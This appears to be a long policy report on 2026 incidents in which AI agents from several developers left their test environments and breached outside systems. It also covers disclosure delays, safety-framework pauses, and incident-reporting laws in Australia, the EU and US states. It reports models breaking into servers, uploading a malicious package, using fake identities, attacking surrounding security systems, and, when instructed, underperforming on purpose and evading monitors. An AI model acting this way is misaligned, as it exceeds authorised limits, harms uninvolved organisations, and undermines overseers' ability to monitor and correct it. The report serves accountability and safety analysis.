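Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. The Medicare warning took 83 days. One case reported by the company itself is weak evidence, but most of the 83 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, so faster detection should help more than a promise to report breaches sooner once they are found. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites.

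### What Australia has done since

In September the government commissioned a rapid review by its own departments and agencies. On November 10 it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese said companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but the recommendation itself is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and gives no start date.

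Australia may soon require companies to report breaches by their AI agents. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies must notify the government, which plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report these breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law.

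The bill would also create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could punish companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

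Prosecuting OpenAI looks unlikely. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. This would remove the need to prove intent, which is the obstacle in the Hugging Face case. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Courts would have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a kind of test that few people outside these companies have run.

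The government has not released the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that Australia already had very good cyber protections. His claim is hard to reconcile with a breach that the agency didn't notice in 12 weeks, and nobody outside the government can check it without the findings.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's also left their tests. On July 30 the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems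 ran it.

Meta followed on August 5. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Google confirmed a case around the third week of September. Its Gemini model got into several systems by guessing login details, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

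The table compares these cases with three of OpenAI's. "Unknown" means that the reports cited for a case give no date.

| Case (2026) | Occurred | Company knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 54 days to discovery, 29 to notice, 14 to announcement |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Earlier in the year | Unknown, but weeks before the public | Unknown | By September 7 | Weeks from discovery to publication |
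| OpenAI, New South Wales | About a week before October 6 | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By October 6 | At most 2 days to notice |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 | 91 to 120 days from the first breach to publication |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | "Months" to publication |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About September 19 | Unknown |

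The time between discovery and notice matters most for judging a company's conduct, because the company could have warned the victim during that time and did not. Both dates are known only in the Medicare case, and much of that detail comes from a senator's request for documents. A long gap between a breach and its publication, like Anthropic's, could mean that the company withheld the news or that it had only just looked for breaches. Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public on July 21. If that search found the breaches, Anthropic published within nine days of starting to look.

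The German wiki is the least flattering case for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of the company's agents took over the site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees but, at least in Fortune's summary, did not address the claim about executives.

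### One supplier, several failures

When several companies make similar mistakes within a few months, a shared supplier is one possible cause. Realistic hacking tests take specialised skills to build, and developers sometimes buy them from outside firms. A firm that serves several developers will probably reuse its software. If its standard test leaves a connection to the internet open, or uses a made-up company name that turns out to belong to a real company, every customer gets the same fault. AFP's short account of the Anthropic and Google breaches names no contractor, so this explanation is unconfirmed and needs checking against each company's own statement.

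Suppose four developers each build their own test, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving it open. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, and the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If they instead buy the same test from one supplier with the same 10 percent error rate, the chance of any failure drops to 10 percent, but a failure then affects all four. The average number of failures is 0.4 either way.

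When developers share a test supplier, the first to notice a fault can protect the others by telling the supplier, who can then repair every test at once. But a confidentiality agreement might stop the supplier from passing on the warning, and if the developer and supplier each think the other is responsible, each may leave it to the other to call the victim. A contract could specify in advance who calls the victim and how soon.

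### When the tester has the records

Between July 25 and 28, agents misbehaved in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions, according to AAP, an Australian news agency. In one breach, an agent used fake identities, but the institute did not say whose agent it was.

In the other cases, a victim or a government had to ask the developer what had happened, but here the developer was asking. Anthropic said it was working with the institute to obtain more details. A public body that runs a test can also describe it without the developer's permission, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed. But the institute was reporting a failure in its own test, so it had some of the same reasons as a company to be discreet.

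The institute did not name the agent's developer, which led to guesswork. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and dangers, thought the agent was Anthropic's because the breach matched neither of the two cases that OpenAI had disclosed. That inference holds only if OpenAI had disclosed all its cases and no third company's agent was involved. He nevertheless criticised Anthropic for its model's deception of a real person. If the institute knew whose agent it was, adding a sentence to name the developer would have been fairer to both companies.

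### Reasons to wait

Kwon said OpenAI waited because it needed to investigate, and that reason has some force. A false alarm wastes the victim's time, and a company with billions of old runs to search will find many suspicious ones. But the investigation did not produce a reliable notice. The September 10 email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. A briefing for the minister eight days later said much the same. OpenAI's apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to extracts in IT-Online. An early message saying which server to check and when the agent had been there would have been more useful than a reassuring one four weeks later.

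Security is a better reason, though only for delaying publication. Announcing that the Medicare server would accept commands from anyone, while it was still online, would have invited others to try. Security researchers usually tell the owner of a flawed system privately and publish after the owner has fixed it. By that practice, OpenAI should have written in August, and the government could have announced the problem soon after September 15.

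OpenAI's deadlines don't separate the two kinds of disclosure very well. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on September 16, six days after the email to Services Australia, along with reports on six other incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable, and a breach like the one at Medicare would probably be one of them. Kwon's promise to the committee to notify victims immediately is stricter than the framework, and it would be easier to hold OpenAI to that promise if the framework included it.

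Liability gives any company a motive to keep quiet, though nobody at the hearing offered it as a reason. Suppose that a company would lose 10 units in claims and bad publicity by telling a victim, and 50 if it kept quiet and was caught. It would lose less on average by keeping quiet if the chance of being caught was below 10/50, or 20 percent. The chance may well be lower when the victim has noticed nothing. A fine of 150 for failing to report would raise the loss from being caught to 200, which would lower the threshold to 10/200, or 5 percent. The Australian government is also expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. If that halved the loss from telling, the threshold would be 2.5 percent.

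The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could discourage companies from reporting breaches, because a report may give prosecutors evidence. If the risk of prosecution added 30 units to the cost of the breach whether the company told the victim or was caught, the threshold with the fine but without the protection would be 40/230, or about 17 percent, which is close to its starting value. Australia can have both the offence and prompt reports only if the protection for companies that report also covers criminal penalties.

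The risk to the people whose systems are open weighs against all these reasons. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and no one has reported that anybody else used the same weakness. Services Australia was lucky, because for 29 days it could not protect itself against something OpenAI knew about. Burke said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about 10 hours with AI. Even if the true figure were a hundred times longer, or about six weeks, a month's silence would use up most of the time a victim has to fix the weakness.

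## Safety frameworks under pressure: thresholds, pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI wrote its own rules for how soon it tells a victim about a breach and for when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. The rules on dangerous models are in its safety framework, and in 2026 one of its models reached the framework's highest level for the first time. Other developers have similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three of them and finds that each sets conditions for halting development if safeguards are too weak.

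### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The table shows the thresholds for cyberattacks.

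| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Strong security during development; safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release; a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

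Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. In one biology test, the model has to find the errors in laboratory procedures. The chosen score is 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile result among 12 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest major model, reports that Astra scored 48.4 percent. After a high score, OpenAI still weighs other evidence and can ask experts for a deeper study before deciding whether the model has reached the threshold.

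The staff then write two reports, one describing what the model can do and the other listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

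Other companies also kept the decision largely in-house, with no vote for regulators. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils.

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. Unlike red-teaming, which tests the model and the barriers around it, drills test how staff respond to alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

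### Astra, from warning to release

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced stricter security for the model and paused only the internal work on it that did not yet comply. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

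The evidence for the Critical level came partly from benchmarks, which had problems. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning 41 known flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different one from memory.

The expert tests are more convincing. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to break into a browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system using flaws that nobody knew about. The specialists could supervise but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that this version lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Breaking into the kernel took less than 12 hours.

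Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, which means more than one browser and one kernel. OpenAI could have argued on these grounds that Astra was still only High, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

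OpenAI also restricted what most customers could do with Astra. In the company's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. OpenAI planned to open up Daybreak Blue after a small group of testers had tried the advanced features.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

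OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It did not halt all development of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards, but the rule for Critical models requires a halt.

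OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On August 7 it suspected that Astra was Critical but had not yet decided. When a model merely seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on the safeguards, and it did. By the time it classified Astra as Critical, it considered those safeguards ready.

The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI chooses when to decide whether a model is Critical. For 25 days it continued some work on a model it thought might be Critical, and the halting rule did not clearly apply. A less careful company could postpone the decision for much longer.

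The rule is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, and OpenAI doesn't have to show anyone that it meets that standard. The 2025 framework specifies security controls only for the High level, and in it OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* mentions no new version. The controls OpenAI introduced in August may amount to a Critical standard, but outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

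So OpenAI followed the framework's procedure and, to a fair extent, its purpose. It delayed valuable work and added monitoring that it estimated would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity monitored. But it did not "halt further development" as an ordinary reader would understand the phrase.

The standard for release is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that this could describe the right safeguards for any level of danger. The vagueness matters in the case of Astra, which OpenAI put through tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But on September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the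 system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because a model may realise that it is being tested.

Astra is also harder to monitor through its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. Under the framework, the case for the safeguards must hold even if a model this capable can undermine them. OpenAI responds that it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is evidence that Astra probably won't try to evade the monitors, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold if it did.

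Outside testers could not have settled this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) had argued in April that evaluators could not verify whether a model was safe to release, and that companies did not have to listen to them. Irregular and others tested Astra's abilities and safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership decided what was sufficient.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

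Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers.

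Semafor reported that the reason was to avoid slowing development. This can also be defended on safety grounds, because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards and then have less influence on how others build AI.

Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses", which fits the new condition. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race no company does. If every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would have to pause in a close race, which is when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest. Company teams in Intelligence Rising gave in to that temptation. With an unconditional promise, rivals at least know that one competitor will stop, which might make it easier for them to stop as well.

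OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition, but a narrower one. The company may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

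On August 14 Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A few days later OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. But on August 31 Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. Neither company acted as its policy would have suggested, since Anthropic stopped some of its work after weakening its promise to do so, and OpenAI continued part of its work although it had a rule about halting.

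### What the companies paused

Most of the halts in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Agents may also have tools and network access at this stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the scope of the August halts, and the table lists them alongside the others.

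| Developer and activity | Trigger | Exact scope | Length | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, use of models in research | Hugging Face attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | From July; lifted case by case | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, RL training | Hugging Face attack | Latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI |
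| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The attack and Astra's cyber abilities | One large run; smaller runs continued | Until August 28 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, work on Astra | Possible Critical level | Only work that did not meet the new security rules | From August 7; much of it still paused on August 18 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, tests and training | Probably its models' breaches during tests | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Anthropic |
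| OpenAI, training and tool use | A research model reached the internet in September | Most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | OpenAI; outside reviewers had not verified its repairs |

Headlines can make a pause sound broader than it is. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, an article in TIME, Heath (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "paused frontier training efforts". OpenAI's own statement described a narrower pause, lasting two weeks and covering one kind of training on models meant for release. The pause did not cover research prototypes, although the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one.

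Outsiders could not easily check even the narrow claim. A cloud provider can see whether its chips are busy, but it may not know which model they are training. To check the claim, an outsider would need to see OpenAI's job records, which OpenAI controls.

A breach led to most of these halts. Only the pause on non-compliant Astra work came mainly from a capability threshold, the mechanism that safety frameworks are supposed to provide. One reason is that thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas the July attack also depended on how OpenAI had isolated its agents. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it thought most dangerous, and so had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools.

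The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on September 1. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By September 25, OpenAI had announced its broadest halt of the year, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

During that halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company says the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, and that it repaired the weaknesses before resuming on October 1. This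 was a good use of a pause, but the agents still found these routes after two months of work on the barriers.

METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the July attack, also reported weaknesses in October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

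OpenAI restarted its largest run in August 2026, and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models in October. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it is unclear whether the October restart included them.

### Models that stayed inside

A developer can also withhold a finished model from the public. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI had described the previous Astra as its most aligned model, so progress on this problem had not carried over reliably to the next version.

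Meta delayed a model in its Muse series. On September 15, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in presenting the delay as proof that companies could restrain themselves.

Withholding a release protects the public from criminals who would misuse the model, and customers from an agent that exceeds its instructions. It does much less to prevent breaches like those of 2026, because those mostly began in tests and training. If OpenAI's staff keep using GPT-6.1 Astra for research, the company is still running a model that doesn't stay within its limits. A withheld model therefore needs the same isolation and monitoring as one that customers use.

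Safety decisions are also hard to tell from commercial ones. A model that doesn't stay within its limits would annoy customers as well as endanger them, and delaying its release gives the company time to improve it. If the company published the test that the model failed and the result required for release, outsiders could at least see whether the reason for the delay still applied when the model came out.

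### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents kill people. Listing completed tests is not enough, because the developer has to explain why they justify the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

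The idea already has precedents in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for "an affirmative case" about the risks from models with misaligned goals. OpenAI's existing report on safeguards is close to a safety case, because it connects each route to severe harm with evidence about the measures against it.

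OpenAI's framework lists claims that such an argument could use against a misaligned model, and Astra shows how hard some of them would be to defend:

- The model can't carry out a severe attack by itself. This is no longer available for Astra, which found and exploited unknown flaws without help.
- The model's values or its obedience to instructions would stop it. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from tests that the model may recognise.
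- People and other AI systems would catch it. Astra's ability to evade some monitors weakens this claim.
- The model can't reach anything important. In one internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 software barriers modelled on those in OpenAI's systems, although the company says its security doesn't depend on those barriers alone.

Several imperfect barriers can still support a good safety case if they fail independently. If monitoring misses one escape in ten and the network barrier independently fails one time in ten (invented figures), both fail together one time in 100. But an agent that gets through the network barrier may use the same access to disable the monitoring, and the chance of both failing could then be close to one in ten. A safety case would have to address this possibility explicitly, so reviewers would know which assumption to challenge.

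A developer that had to make its case before training, rather than before release, would have to do so without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. It would have to rely on evidence from smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August before restarting the large one. A sensible rule would approve training only up to a stated level of ability and require a new case beyond it. The developer would then have to test often enough to notice when the model reached that level.

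The main advantage is that training would stop unless somebody could justify continuing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts shifts the burden of proof in the same way. This might not have prevented the escape in September, since somebody can argue convincingly for continuing and still miss a configuration error, but a reviewer would have been entitled to ask for the break-out tests that OpenAI ran only afterwards.

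The proposal's effect depends largely on who reviews the case. If the Safety Advisory Group reviews it and the chief executive makes the final decision, the proposal improves the documentation but keeps the process that approved Astra. An outside reviewer who could reject the argument would change more, but would need access to the evidence, people able to judge it, and the authority to delay a very expensive training run.

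## Laws that require incident reports, audits and access

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. Developers can't rewrite these laws the way Anthropic rewrote its own safety framework in February 2026. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits, and the EU can demand access to a model. But if an agent breaks into a stranger's server and injures nobody, as several did in 2026, the incident probably falls outside all three state laws, and people disagree about whether the European law covers it.

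### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act places its strictest rules for AI model developers on those that make "general-purpose models with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to threaten public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* requires the developers to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

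The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds details such as deadlines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they obey the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

California's SB 53 was the first American law of this kind. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the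 final version omits outside audits and lowers the fines. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which is largely similar to the other two laws but also requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Frontier developers, much as in California | Frontier developers, much as in California |
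| What they report | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
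| Audits | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | None | None | Yearly, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Date of effect | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

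California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline when someone's life is at risk. In Illinois, the developer then has 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety authority (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

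Two more California measures, as originally written, proposed oversight of those who check developers' work. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Neither measure has much bearing on when a developer must report a breach.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an agent internally, and the agent enters another company's server and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt, and the developer doesn't find out for two months. Several breaches in 2026 were much like this.

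SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The closest to this case is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but no one was injured here. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. A third is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, which also counts only if it results in death or injury.

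The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A report might therefore be due if the agent falsified its logs to hide the break-in from its developer, but probably not if it only used an internet connection that somebody had left open. The developer itself decides whether it must report, and if it decides not to, California may never learn what happened.

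New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so they probably treat the break-in the same way. New York's earlier version would have come closer to covering it. Its reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A developer could still have argued that one copied folder did not show such a risk, but the absence of injuries alone would not have settled the matter.

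The state laws do cover risks from companies' internal use of their models. According to IRMI, an incident report in New York must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The break-in falls outside these laws because it caused less harm than they require, not because it happened during a test.

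The EU's AI Act may not apply to a test at all. Its definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property or the environment" and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to data protection. Whether copying files meets this definition depends partly on what the files contained. The Code of Practice is more helpful because its list of incidents includes a "serious cybersecurity breach", with a first report due within five days.

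IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes "research, development or prototyping activities" before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it doesn't include an escape. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 115, one of the explanatory notes at the beginning of the Act, says they should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

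One way to reconcile these passages is to read the duties as starting when a model goes on sale and covering its further development from then on. A prototype that the company never sells would be exempt. On this reading, the Act could cover only part of the Hugging Face attack, because the attack involved both a research model and one that OpenAI sells.

The table shows when a report would be due in each place if the developer discovered the break-in on day 60 and the law applied.

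| Law | Is a report due? | Latest day | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 75 | Whether the agent deceived its developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | 63 | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | 63 | The same |
| EU AI Act, for a company that signed the Code | Probably, if the Act applies | 65 | Whether the Act covers internal tests, and how serious the breach was |

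None of these deadlines starts at the break-in itself, so the two-month delay doesn't make the report late. A developer that never searches its records would never face a deadline. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to track serious incidents, including by monitoring the news and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These measures wouldn't help if the victim hadn't noticed the break-in either.

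The laws also place the duty to report on the company that trained the model, even though someone else may have run the test. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's breaches followed a configuration error at Irregular, its testing partner. A contractor that has never trained a frontier model has no duty to report under the state laws, even if it holds the only complete records.

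None of these reports goes to the owner of the server, so the agency would alert the victim only if someone there thought to call. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### The European Commission's powers

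The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its powers go well beyond receiving reports:

- It can send a binding request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for that purpose.
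- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- It can fine the developer for breaking the rules, refusing access, or answering a request incorrectly.

Taking a model off the European market does little about a prototype that was never on that market, which an American company could keep testing in its own data centre. The threat of a fine matters more for breaches during internal tests.

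The Commission first used its powers on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other, about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name.

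*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office was asking advanced developers whether they run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

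In November, the Commission sent the companies further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. It had the replies by November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings would begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

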